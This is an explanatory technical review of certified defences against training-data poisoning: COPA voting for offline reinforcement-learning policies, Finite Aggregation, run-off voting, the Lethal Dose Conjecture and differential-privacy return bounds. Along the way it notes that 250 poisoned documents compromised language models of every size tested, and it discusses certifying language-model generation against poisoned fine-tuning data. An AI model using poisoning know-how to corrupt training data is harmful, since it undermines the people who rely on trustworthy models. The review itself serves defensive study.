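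This prediction holds only if the contractor uses the same training procedure and the final dataset differs from the trusted one by no more than the stated number of trajectories. Genuine additions count towards that number, so if the company adds 1,000 new episodes before retraining, the poisoning size is at least 1,000, and a bound computed from the old dataset for a poisoning size of 10 no longer applies. The company would have to check the new episodes and compute the bound again.

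## The 2022 experiments: How much was certified and at what cost

Wu and colleagues tested the three voting rules and COPA-SEARCH on Freeway, Breakout and the Highway driving simulator. With 50 partitions, actions in Freeway tolerated an average poisoning size of about 17, out of a possible 25. In Breakout the average was about 2. The defence required 50 training runs instead of one, and some of the voting rules sharply lowered the policies' scores.

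### Three games and three learning algorithms

For each game, Wu and colleagues trained subpolicies with three learning algorithms. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the average future reward of each action in a state, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. QR-DQN and C51 estimate how likely different amounts of future reward are, not just the average. QR-DQN represents these amounts with a set of equally likely values, while C51 assigns a probability to each value on a fixed list. These two algorithms had done very well in earlier work on offline learning, so DQN serves as the baseline.

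The 2022 experiments split each log into 30 or 50 partitions, and the Highway experiments also used 100. In the certification experiments, TPARL counted votes over four states and DPARL over at most five.

The 2022 experiments measured action stability by computing the threshold at every step of 20 episodes per policy. Atari episodes stopped after 1,000 steps, while Highway episodes could run to their full 30. The return bounds cover only the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

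The same trained subpolicies play all 20 episodes, which differ in the game's chance events. The standard deviations below (the figures after ±) therefore measure variation between episodes, not the variation that would come from retraining the subpolicies.

### How much poisoning the actions tolerated

The table gives the average threshold for subpolicies trained with DQN on 50 partitions.

| Game | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
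|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.78 ± 0.42 | 17.16 ± 0.29 | 16.88 ± 0.45 |
| Breakout | 2.07 ± 0.22 | 1.92 ± 0.30 | 1.55 ± 0.28 |
| Highway | 7.16 ± 1.58 | 6.27 ± 1.61 | 6.32 ± 0.98 |

Under PARL, a threshold is roughly half the vote margin, so the winning action led the runner-up by an average of about 34 votes in Freeway, 15 in Highway and 5 in Breakout.

These numbers are tiny compared with the size of the logs. The PARL average is about one in 7,300 logged trajectories for Freeway and about one in 101,000 for Breakout.

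An average can hide a few very weak states, so Wu and colleagues also report the *stability ratio*. This is the share of steps in an episode whose threshold is at least some poisoning size $k$:

$$\text{stability ratio at } k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbf{1}[\bar K_t \ge k].$$

In the earlier example with six subpolicies, the PARL thresholds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 0. The stability ratio is 7/8 at a poisoning size of 1, 7/8 at 2, and 4/8 at 3. In any episode, these ratios add up to the average threshold, which is 2.25 here.

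The averages therefore limit the possible ratios. No threshold in Freeway can exceed 25, so an average of 16.78 means that at least 48 per cent of steps tolerated a poisoning size of 10. In Breakout, an average of 2.07 means that at most 21 per cent of steps did.

The learning algorithm mattered much less than the game. With PARL and 50 partitions, the averages for the three algorithms ranged from 16.78 to 16.82 in Freeway, from 2.07 to 2.43 in Breakout and from 6.52 to 7.95 in Highway. C51 had the highest average in each game. With 50 partitions, QR-DQN had a lower average than DQN in Highway under all three voting rules, although Wu and colleagues write that QR-DQN and C51 consistently beat DQN.

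### Return bounds for the start of a game

For PARL with 50 DQN subpolicies, the return bounds start from clean returns of 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway.

The bounds start low in the Atari games because the search covered little of each game. Over 1,000 steps, the same policies scored about 11 in Freeway and 60 in Breakout. Liu and colleagues put the default episode lengths at 2,000 steps for Freeway and 600 for Breakout, so the bounds cover a fifth of a Freeway episode and an eighth of a Breakout episode. Scores in both games are whole numbers, so the Breakout bound can only be 2, 1 or 0. Highway gives nearly one point per step, so its bound can fall more gradually.

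Wu and colleagues explain that short episodes are enough for their purpose, which was to compare policies. They tried several lengths, and the policies ranked similarly at each. This is a fair defence of the comparisons, but it doesn't show how far poisoning could lower the score of a full game.

Both temporal rules gave consistently higher bounds than PARL in Freeway, but not in Breakout or Highway. DPARL sometimes did worse than TPARL. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because an attacker can manipulate DPARL's choice of window and because DPARL's bound is looser. Policies with 50 partitions had higher bounds than those with 30.

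Liu and colleagues summarise the Atari curves by the share of trajectories an attacker could poison while the bound still guaranteed more than half of the clean return. They give 0.008 per cent for Freeway and 0.0075 per cent for Breakout, which would be about 10 and 16 trajectories in the original logs. The Breakout figure is surprisingly high, because Wu and colleagues report that Freeway tolerates more poisoning than Breakout, and Breakout's average threshold over 1,000 steps was only about 2. The opening of Breakout may be unusually stable, or the first point may be hard to miss. Either way, a guarantee of one or two points is weak when the policy normally scores about 60.

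### The loss in clean reward

The next table compares the voting policies, which have 50 subpolicies each, with a single policy trained on the whole log. All of them use DQN and were trained on unpoisoned data.

| Game | Single policy | PARL | TPARL, $W=4$ | DPARL, $W_{\max}=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 ± 0.89 | 10.95 ± 0.97 | 11.65 ± 0.65 | 11.90 ± 0.89 |
| Breakout | 97.60 ± 117.28 | 60.25 ± 31.99 | 14.95 ± 7.24 | 45.00 ± 13.44 |
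| Highway | 28.90 ± 0.87 | 29.05 ± 0.62 | 13.43 ± 8.29 | 22.51 ± 8.01 |

The difference between the single policy's average score and PARL's shows how much is lost by splitting the data and voting. PARL lost nothing in Highway and about one point in Freeway. In Breakout, its average was 38 per cent lower, but the single policy's scores varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than their mean. Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$ gives standard errors of about 26 points for the single policy and 7 for PARL, so much of the 37-point difference could be luck.

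Counting older votes lowered scores in Breakout and Highway. TPARL scored a quarter as much as PARL in Breakout and less than half as much in Highway, and these differences are too large to be chance. Scores also fell as the window grew. In Breakout, the average was 60.25 with PARL, 37.90 with a window of two states, 25.90 with three and 14.95 with four. DPARL, which can use the current state alone, lost less. In Freeway, the temporal rules scored slightly higher than PARL.

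Wu and colleagues point out that voting made the Breakout scores much less variable, which they regard as greater stability. This is partly right, since PARL's standard deviation was 53 per cent of its mean, compared with 120 per cent for the single policy. But TPARL's was 48 per cent, only slightly lower than PARL's, and its scores were closer together mainly because they were all low.

### Fifty training runs and slower play

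Wu and colleagues trained every Atari policy for 50 epochs, or rounds of training, of a million randomly drawn samples each, regardless of how much data the policy had. A subpolicy with a fiftieth of the log therefore took as much training as a single policy with all of it. Training 50 subpolicies used 2.5 billion samples instead of 50 million, but the runs don't depend on one another, so a defender with enough computers could do them all at once.

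The finished policy is also slower. DPARL took 79 seconds to run an episode of Freeway with 50 subpolicies and 56 seconds with 30, so each additional subpolicy added about a second. Over 1,000 steps, 79 seconds is 79 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for a single policy. The delay would be negligible for a hospital policy that makes one decision an hour, but it might matter in a car.

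### Why older votes helped only in Freeway

Wu and colleagues attribute these results to temporal continuity, which they see in Freeway but not in Breakout or Highway. Highway is the only environment where they measured how often the policies changed action, and fewer changes went with lower scores there for both DPARL and TPARL. Across the three algorithms and three partition numbers, PARL changed its action at 49 to 62 per cent of steps, DPARL at 33 to 40 per cent and TPARL at 18 to 31 per cent.

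Frequent changes of action can reduce the thresholds as well as the score. Suppose that all 50 subpolicies vote to steer left at each of two steps, then right at each of the next two. Under PARL, the threshold is 24 or 25 at every step, depending on how ties break. After the fourth step, TPARL with a window of four states has 100 votes for each direction, so its threshold is 0 even though the subpolicies agreed at every step.

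This mechanism fits the Highway results well. The evidence for Breakout is less direct, but the score fell steadily as the window grew, which suggests that older votes were delaying necessary changes of direction.

### A small gain and a large claim

Wu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that methods such as temporal aggregation "can significantly improve the certifications". The average thresholds give this only limited support. Each game has 12 comparisons with PARL, one for each combination of three algorithms, two temporal rules and two partition counts (30 and 50).

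In Freeway, the temporal rules had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.10 to 0.79 of a trajectory, or at most 6 per cent. In the table above, TPARL's gain of 0.38 is probably real, given the small variation between episodes, but DPARL's gain of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

In Breakout and Highway, the temporal rules had the lower average in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were for TPARL in Breakout with 30 partitions, where the average rose from 1.08 to 1.28 trajectories with DQN and from 1.10 to 1.42 with C51. These gains of less than one trajectory came with a loss of about three-quarters of the policy's score, which fell from 58.65 to 13.50 with DQN and from 51.80 to 13.55 with C51.

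The return bounds support the claim better, since the temporal rules beat PARL consistently in Freeway. Average thresholds can also miss improvements in the weakest states. Even so, "significantly" is too strong for the measured thresholds, and the benefit appeared reliably in only one of the three games. The body of the paper describes the results more carefully, reporting that PARL often does better in Breakout and Highway. PARL is the safer choice unless a defender has good reason to expect the right action to stay the same from step to step.

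### More partitions or more data in each

More partitions raise the ceiling on the thresholds but leave each subpolicy with less data. If $m(u)$ is the average vote margin as a share of all $u$ votes, the average threshold under PARL is roughly

$$\frac{u \, m(u)}{2}.$$

Increasing the number of partitions $u$ raises the average threshold as long as the relative margin $m(u)$, which measures the subpolicies' agreement, falls by a smaller factor than $u$ rises. If doubling $u$ cut $m(u)$ by more than half, the average threshold would fall.

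The table shows that under PARL with DQN, the ceiling rose from 15 to 25 when the number of partitions rose from 30 to 50.

| Game | Average threshold, 30 and 50 partitions | Share of the ceiling | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.90 and 16.78 | 66% and 67% | 10.90 and 10.95 |
| Breakout | 1.08 and 2.07 | 7% and 8% | 58.65 and 60.25 |
| Highway | 4.38 and 7.16 | 29% and 29% | 28.07 and 29.05 |

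The thresholds grew about as fast as the number of partitions, or faster in Breakout. In this range, adding partitions required more computing but did not lower the clean reward, so the experiments never reached the point where further splitting does harm, as it did for images on CIFAR-10.

One reason is that the Atari logs were so large. With 50 partitions, each subpolicy still had about 2,400 episodes of Freeway or 4,200 of Breakout. Wu and colleagues plotted the training of five Freeway subpolicies and found that, even with this much data, some failed to learn. Most learned more slowly than a policy trained on all the data but eventually scored about as well. A minority of bad subpolicies cannot outvote a large majority of good ones, but each failure can still reduce the margin, and failures might become more common with less data.

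The results are therefore a poor guide to tasks where data are scarce. The hospital log of 3,608 stays could not fill even two partitions with as many episodes as each Freeway subpolicy had. However, when Liu and colleagues re-ran PARL in 2025 with 50 partitions and much smaller logs, DQN's average threshold was 10.1 in Freeway and 6.6 in Breakout, so the effect of the log does not depend on size alone.

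## 2022 to 2026: Tighter voting rules and the limits of any vote

A COPA threshold depends on the number of partitions and on how clearly the subpolicies agree. After 2022, researchers found ways to certify more poisoning from the same amount of data, but they worked almost entirely with classifiers. No later partition-based certificate for offline reinforcement learning has turned up; the later certificate by Liu and colleagues uses noise instead. Whether the better voting rules would help policies must therefore be inferred mostly from the proofs.

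### Overlapping training sets

In a plain vote, each bad image reaches one classifier, and the proof has to assume that this classifier was voting for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets each image reach several classifiers. A bad image can then affect more classifiers, but they rarely all vote for the winner, so part of the attacker's effort is wasted on classifiers that were already voting for another label.

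Finite Aggregation has two parameters, $u$ and $d$. A hash function splits the training data into $ud$ small buckets, and a second fixed rule copies each bucket into $d$ of $ud$ training sets. Each set holds $d$ buckets, or about $1/u$ of the data, the same share as in a plain vote with $u$ partitions. The defender trains one classifier on each set, and all $ud$ classifiers vote.

Wang and colleagues give an example with six classifiers, of which three vote "cat" and one each votes "dog", "deer" and "bird". In a plain vote, one bad image can switch a vote from "cat" to "dog" and create a tie at two each. With $d = 2$ there are twelve classifiers, of which six vote "cat" and two vote for each of the other classes. Each bucket feeds two classifiers, which in this example never both vote "cat". One bad image can therefore turn at most one "cat" vote and one other vote into "dog", and "cat" still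 wins by five votes to four.

In general, let $c$ be the winning label, $c'$ a rival and $f_i(x)$ the vote of classifier $i$. A bad sample in bucket $j$ can shrink the lead of $c$ over $c'$ by at most

$$q_j = \sum_{i \text{ uses } j} \left(1 + \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) = c] - \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) = c']\right).$$

A captured classifier reduces the lead by two votes if it voted for $c$, by one if it voted for a third label, and by zero if it already voted for $c'$. The label is safe at poisoning size $K$ if, for every rival, the $K$ largest values of $q_j$ add up to no more than the lead, with the usual allowance for ties. TPARL's threshold uses the same kind of sum, but in TPARL one capture changes a single subpolicy's votes at several time steps.

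Wang and colleagues measured the *certified fraction*, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and certifies at a given poisoning size. It rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with almost no change in accuracy on clean data. All three gains required $d = 32$, which meant training 32 times as many classifiers, or 1,600 networks on CIFAR-10 with $u = 50$. In that setting, the new bound gave 38 per cent of test images a larger certified size than the plain bound did for the same votes, and the average increase for those images was 1.18.

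### A second round

A classifier that votes for a third label doesn't affect which of the top two labels wins, even though it has scored both. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round of voting. In the first round, each classifier votes for the label it scored highest. In the second, every classifier votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scored higher.

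Suppose seven classifiers look at a road sign, and ties go to "stop" first and "yield" second.

| Number of classifiers | First-round vote | Second-round vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | Yield | Yield |
| 1 | Speed limit | Stop |
| 1 | No entry | Stop |

In a plain vote, "stop" wins three to two, and a single switched vote reverses the score, so the threshold is 0. In the run-off, "stop" wins five to two, so it still wins four to three after one switch but loses after a second.

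The certificate must cover other attacks too. The attacker could eliminate "stop" in the first round by putting two other labels ahead of it, which also takes two switches here. Or the attacker could replace "yield" in the second round with a label that does better against "stop", which may mean taking votes away from "yield". If only its own supporter prefers "speed limit" or "no entry" to "stop", this takes at least three switches. The smallest successful attack needs two switches, so the threshold is 1.

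The run-off raised the certified fraction over the plain vote by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. It needs no extra training. Rezaei and colleagues trained the classifiers for one CIFAR-10 experiment in about 3 hours, while Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$ took 47.3 hours. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy on clean data, because it also counts votes from classifiers whose predicted label was neither of the top two.

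Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of more than 27 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10, but most of it comes from using more networks per partition. They trained 32 networks on each partition with different random seeds and averaged their scores to determine that partition's vote. Adding the run-off to this ensemble gained at most 3.70 points on CIFAR-10.

### What these rules could do for a policy

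Neither proof is specific to images, so a defender could hash whole trajectories into buckets, or hold a run-off between the two actions with the most votes. We found no published test of either rule on offline-trained policies, so the estimates below are inferred.

A run-off could use the action values that DQN already computes as its scores. Each subpolicy only has to rank two actions, so it doesn't matter if one network's values are generally larger than another's. In the earlier Freeway example, 31 subpolicies vote to move forward, 14 to wait and 5 to move back, and the threshold is 8. If all five that voted to move back prefer moving forward to waiting, the second round is 36 to 14 and the threshold rises to 10, assuming at least four of the 14 that voted to wait prefer moving forward to moving back. If all five prefer waiting, the second round is 31 to 19 and the threshold falls to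 5.

The run-off therefore helps only if the minority's second choices tend to favour the winner. That tendency may be less reliable for offline learners than for image classifiers, because a subpolicy's value estimate for an action that rarely appears in its log may be little better than a guess. With only two actions, such as starting vasopressin or not, a run-off has no effect.

The possible gain from Finite Aggregation has a simple upper limit. Let $m$ be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. Each classifier uses $d$ buckets, so the average of $q_j$ over all buckets is $d(1+m)$, and the $K$ largest values must average at least that much. The threshold therefore cannot exceed

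$$\frac{um}{1+m}, \quad \text{compared with about } \frac{um}{2} \text{ in a plain vote.}$$

When the vote is unanimous, $m = 1$ and the two are equal, so the ceiling is still $u/2$. The threshold can rise more when the vote is close. With the margins measured in the COPA experiments, the average threshold could rise from about 2 to at most about 4 in Breakout, and from about 17 to at most about 20 in Freeway.

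At $d = 32$, the 50 subpolicies would become 1,600, and training them on COPA's Atari schedule would take 80 billion samples instead of 2.5 billion. At the speed measured for DPARL in Freeway, one decision would take about two and a half seconds unless the subpolicies ran in parallel. A defender with that much computing power might do better to train several networks on each partition and average them, as in the stronger ensemble for images. Some of COPA's Freeway subpolicies failed to learn at all, and averaging over several seeds might correct those votes.

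Either rule would protect only single actions at first. To bound the return, COPA-SEARCH would also need a valid possible action set for the new rule. The run-off proof is a starting point because it bounds separately how much poisoning it would take to elect each rival action.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better counting leaves a more basic limit in place, which is that each voter needs enough data to learn the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this limits every defence, whether or not it uses a vote. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to classify a given input correctly. Then, according to the conjecture, no defence with a training set of size $N$ can tolerate more than the order of

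$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned samples and still be accurate on that input. The intuition is that if the attacker has poisoned about $N/n$ samples, a random draw of $n$ samples contains about one bad one, so the learner can't count on a clean lesson of the necessary length.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three idealised problems. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match groups to labels. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner must memorise each label. In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points.

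If the conjecture holds in general, voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender can make $N/n$ partitions of $n$ samples each, and if the winner's lead is a share $m$ of the votes, the threshold is about $mN/2n$, which is within a constant factor of the limit. A much stronger defence would then require learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on more varied, artificially altered copies of the images, so that each classifier needed fewer originals to reach the same accuracy. This allowed more partitions, and the tolerable poisoning roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB at similar accuracy.

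Applied to trajectories, the conjecture would mean that a task requiring many episodes to learn is fragile under any defence. If a vasopressin policy took 500 hospital stays to learn, the limit for the log of 3,608 stays would be on the order of 7 bad stays. This figure is not a certificate, because the conjecture leaves the constant unspecified. As with the plain vote, a longer log would raise the number of bad stays that a defence could tolerate but not their share of the log.

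Applying the conjecture here is an inference, because it concerns classifiers trained on independent samples. The 2021 theory of corrupted offline data gives this inference some support. With $d$ state-action pairs, a learner needs at least on the order of $d$ records to see them all, while an attacker who can alter a share $1/d$ of the log can falsify every record of the rarest pair. The share of corruption a learner can tolerate is therefore again inversely proportional to the amount of data the task requires.

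The conjectured limit applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overstate how well attacks work on many inputs at once, because a single set of poisoned samples may not work against all of them. For policies, the conjecture is therefore more directly relevant to the stability of one action than to the return, unless one action decides the episode.

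A real system may also fail far below the limit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The conjectured limit grows with the dataset, but a model needs a suitable defence to benefit from that.

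### When the partitions are too small

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that partitioning can greatly reduce accuracy when there is too little data to split. They classify the nodes of a network from a few labelled examples. On one standard dataset, a single model classified about 79 per cent of nodes correctly, while a vote over 80 partitions of the labels classified only about 40 per cent correctly. With 281 partitions, each would hold four labels on average, fewer than the task's seven classes.

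To address this, Gosch and colleagues let each model label more nodes itself and then train on its most confident guesses. The certificate remains valid because each model's guesses depend only on its own partition and on data the attacker cannot alter. They also prove a general version of the voting theorem that allows all partitions to share data known to be clean.

A hospital that audited 500 of its 3,608 stays could apply that theorem by giving all 500 to each of 50 subpolicies, along with about 62 unaudited stays apiece. The thresholds would then apply only to bad stays among the unaudited ones. These thresholds would probably be high because the subpolicies would have learned mostly from the same records, but the unaudited stays might add little to the policy for the same reason.

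### Counting what it takes to capture a voter

All of these rules are based on the assumption that one bad record is enough to control a voter. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for attacks that change only labels in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. For each classifier, they calculate how many labels in its partition an attacker would have to change to obtain each possible vote. They then find the smallest total number of label changes that would change the ensemble's result.

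Suppose ten classifiers split seven to three and the winner takes ties. The attacker needs to switch three classifiers, so the plain method certifies the vote against two changed labels. If each switch takes 40 changed labels, the attacker needs 120, and the vote can withstand 119. The certified number is therefore no longer capped at half the number of partitions. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels at the median with 10 partitions than the plain method did with 1,000.

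This would be the most valuable advance for COPA, since it would allow fewer subpolicies with more data each, but it is also the hardest to transfer. The exact calculation works for infinitely wide networks, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the existing alternative for ordinary networks as very loose. A poisoned trajectory can also contain invented states and many false transitions, not just one wrong label. The closest match would be a policy that learns to copy logged actions, with an attacker who can change only those actions.

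### Agents, demonstrations and text

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, apply the vote to policies, but not to offline ones. In federated reinforcement learning, many agents gather experience in their own environments and send updates to a server, which merges them into a shared policy. Here, a hash of each agent's ID assigns it to a group, each group trains its own policy, and the policies vote on the action. The paper certifies single actions using PARL's formula, with malicious agents in place of bad trajectories, but gives no bound on return.

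Under the strongest attack on the Cart Pole balancing task, one robust method of merging updates earned a reward of 101.4 without groups and the maximum of 500 with five groups and a vote. The certificate does not guarantee this result, because five groups can tolerate at most two malicious agents and the test had nine among 30. Simple averaging remained vulnerable even with the vote, which suggests that much of the protection came from robust merging inside each group.

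Fang and colleagues also handle continuous actions, which COPA cannot. They combine the policies' actions by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If $b$ of $u$ groups are bad, the combined action moves by at most

$$\frac{2w(u - b)}{u - 2b},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between any group's original action and the original median. If 50 policies choose steering angles within 3 degrees of the median, five bad groups can shift the result by at most 6.75 degrees, and 20 can shift it by at most 18. The proof depends only on how many actions change, so the same bound should hold for 50 offline subpolicies, though no test of this has turned up.

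Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations. We found no partition-based certificate made specifically for it. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) examines attacks and describes itself as the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning. COPA's proof should cover imitation learning with discrete actions, since it holds for almost any learning algorithm. The certificate would protect one action and count poisoned data in whole demonstrations, but there are no measured thresholds to report.

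The closest test of the newer rules on a sequence of decisions comes from text generation, where a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits the data used for the last stage of training and has the resulting models vote on each token. As in a policy's episode, one change affects everything after it, so the paper certifies a passage only up to the smallest threshold among its tokens.

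| Data | Unit partitioned | What the certificate covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of calls to software tools | One training example | The model does not make a different valid call | At the median, an attacker must poison at least 249 of 50,000 examples |
| Human preferences between answers | One pair of answers | The first token stays the same | With 9 poisoned pairs, 45.5% of prompts in a plain vote and 62.0% with a run-off |

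The preference result is for OLMo-1B, a small language model, with 20 partitions. The run-off helped the two other models even more, raising the share from 9.6 to 42.4 per cent for one and from 22.5 to 53.9 per cent for the other. This is encouraging for policies, but a run-off has much less to recover in a game with three actions than in a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so that many votes can go to third choices. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the text gets longer. The run-off protected the first 8.1 tokens on average with one poisoned pair, and less than one token with nine poisoned pairs.

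For the tool calls, Ghitu and Wicker used 500 partitions of 100 examples each. Such small partitions were enough because every model started from the same pretrained network. The certificate holds only if that network is clean. The vote gave the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the pretrained network alone. Starting from a network pretrained on trusted data could help offline policies in the same way. Running so many models is still slow, however, and a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3.

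Ghitu and Wicker also certify protection against a particular harmful token, by finding how many votes an attacker must change to make it win. They present this as the first algorithm for guarantees against targeted attacks. In 2022, COPA had already used the same kind of count for a single state to compute its possible action set, as a step towards its return bound.

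## 2025: Certificates from noisy training

COPA lets each poisoned trajectory affect only one of the policies that vote on an action. At the same conference three years later, Liu and colleagues presented a method in which a poisoned trajectory may affect every policy, but random noise in training limits how much it can change them. The method gives return bounds for random environments and continuous actions, which COPA cannot handle. Its main result is that it tolerates poisoning of 7.17 per cent of trajectories, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. Most of that gap arises because the percentages are calculated from datasets of very different sizes.

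### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy began as a way to publish results from sensitive records without exposing anyone in them. If adding or removing one person's record barely changes an algorithm's output, the output reveals little about that person. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the same property helps against poisoning, because a false record cannot change a model much if the model depends little on any one record.

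Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure that involves chance, so that the same log can produce many different policies. The procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two logs $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of policies,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, and that training on a hospital's true records has a 50 per cent chance of producing a policy that gives a certain patient vasopressin. After someone changes one record, the chance is still at least $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or 45 per cent. The number $\delta$ allows for a small additional change. (It has nothing to do with the chance that a statistical certificate is wrong, for which Liu and colleagues use the same letter.)

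An attacker may change several records, and *group privacy* extends the guarantee to $r$ of them by applying it $r$ times in a row. In the standard form, given in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), $\epsilon$ grows to $r\epsilon$ and $\delta$ grows to

$$\delta_r = \frac{e^{r\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}\,\delta.$$

### Clipping and noise

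A neural network learns through many small updates to its weights. To protect individual transitions, Liu and colleagues use the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism. For each update, the mechanism picks a few transitions at random and uses them to compute a change to the weights. It then *clips* the change, shrinking it if necessary so that its size is at most $C$, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. In the experiments, the noise level $\sigma$ was between 1 and 3.

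This isn't enough against an attacker who rewrites whole trajectories, because a trajectory of 2,000 transitions could contribute 2,000 separate changes to the network. Liu and colleagues handle this threat by adapting DP-FedAvg, an algorithm that protects all of one user's data at once in federated learning. In each round, it picks trajectories at random and trains a separate copy of the current network on each one. It clips the total change from each trajectory to a size of at most $C$, however long the trajectory is, then averages the clipped changes and adds noise.

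The defender repeats the training 50 times, which produces *policy instances* that differ only by chance. COPA also uses 50 subpolicies, but the policy instances don't require separate partitions of the dataset.

### From privacy to a return bound

Suppose every return lies between 0 and a known maximum $b$. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average return of one trained policy over the chance events in the environment, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average of $C(\pi)$ over the training noise as well. The average of a quantity between 0 and $b$ equals the area under the curve that gives its chance of exceeding each value $x$. The privacy guarantee applies at every $x$, so

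$$J(\pi) = \int_0^b \Pr[C(\pi) > x]\,dx \ \le\ \int_0^b \left(e^{\epsilon}\Pr[C(\pi') > x] + \delta\right)dx = e^{\epsilon}J(\pi') + b\delta,$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy trained on the poisoned log. Rearranging gives the return bound:

$$J(\pi') \ \ge\ e^{-\epsilon}\left(J(\pi) - b\delta\right).$$

For $r$ changes, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ take their values for a group of size $r$. Suppose the clean return is 16 out of a possible 30, and that $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$ for one trajectory.

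| Changed trajectories | $\epsilon$ for the group | $\delta$ for the group | Return bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0016 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.0061 | 2.1 |

Each further trajectory lowers the bound by about a tenth of its remaining value. More noise would lower $\epsilon$ and make the bound fall more slowly, but it would usually also lower the clean return.

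Liu and colleagues get their best results from *Rényi differential privacy*, which keeps closer track of the privacy lost over many updates. It replaces $\delta$ with a number $\alpha > 1$, and the bound becomes

$$J(\pi') \ \ge\ e^{-\epsilon} J(\pi) \left(\frac{J(\pi)}{b}\right)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the clean return of 16 gives a bound of 9.0.

The defender also has to estimate $J(\pi)$. Liu and colleagues play 500 episodes, ten with each instance, and use a standard inequality to allow for sampling error. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the allowance is about $0.087b$, or 2.6 points in the example. The published formula adds this allowance where it should subtract it, which may be a misprint. The inequality requires independent results, but the ten episodes played by each instance share the same training noise. Treating the 50 instances as the independent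 samples would raise the allowance to about $0.28b$, or 8.3 points, so a careful version of the bound would need many more instances.

### Testing a single action

For single actions, the 50 instances vote. The share of instances that choose an action estimates $p$, the probability that a freshly trained instance would choose it. Let $p_1$ be this probability for the winning action and $p_2$ for its strongest rival. Poisoning can lower $p_1$ and raise $p_2$ only as far as the privacy guarantee allows, so the action is safe if

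$$e^{-\epsilon}(p_1 - \delta) \ >\ e^{\epsilon}p_2 + \delta.$$

A computer tries different values of $r$ to find the largest one that passes. That value is the tolerable poisoning threshold for the state.

The number of instances sampled limits the threshold even when they all agree. With three possible actions and 99.9 per cent confidence, a unanimous vote of 50 shows only that $p_1$ is at least 85 per cent and $p_2$ at most 15 per cent. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ per trajectory and $\delta$ is negligible, the threshold is 8. A unanimous vote of 500 would raise it to 20. Adding instances requires only more computing time, whereas raising COPA's ceiling leaves less data for each subpolicy.

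### Chance, continuous actions and a weaker guarantee

The return bound can cover random environments because of the *post-processing property* of differential privacy. Anything computed from a trained policy without looking at the log again has the same privacy guarantee as the policy. Playing an episode is such a computation, even in a random environment. The defender doesn't need to work out which actions an attacker could force, so the method requires no tree search and works for episodes of any length. Actions can be continuous, such as steering angles, or discrete, such as button presses.

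The defender must be able to run complete episodes. A simulator is enough, and it doesn't have to be able to return to an earlier state, which COPA-SEARCH requires. A hospital would still have to use a simulator or try the noisy policies on patients. The action test still requires discrete actions because it counts votes, so a policy with continuous actions gets only the return bound.

In exchange, the guarantees are statistical. A COPA threshold applies with certainty to the 50 subpolicies that the defender trained, whereas the noisy method's threshold applies to the majority choice over all possible training runs, of which the 50 instances are only a sample. Its estimate also has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong in each state. At that maximum rate, an episode of 2,000 steps would contain two wrong estimates on average.

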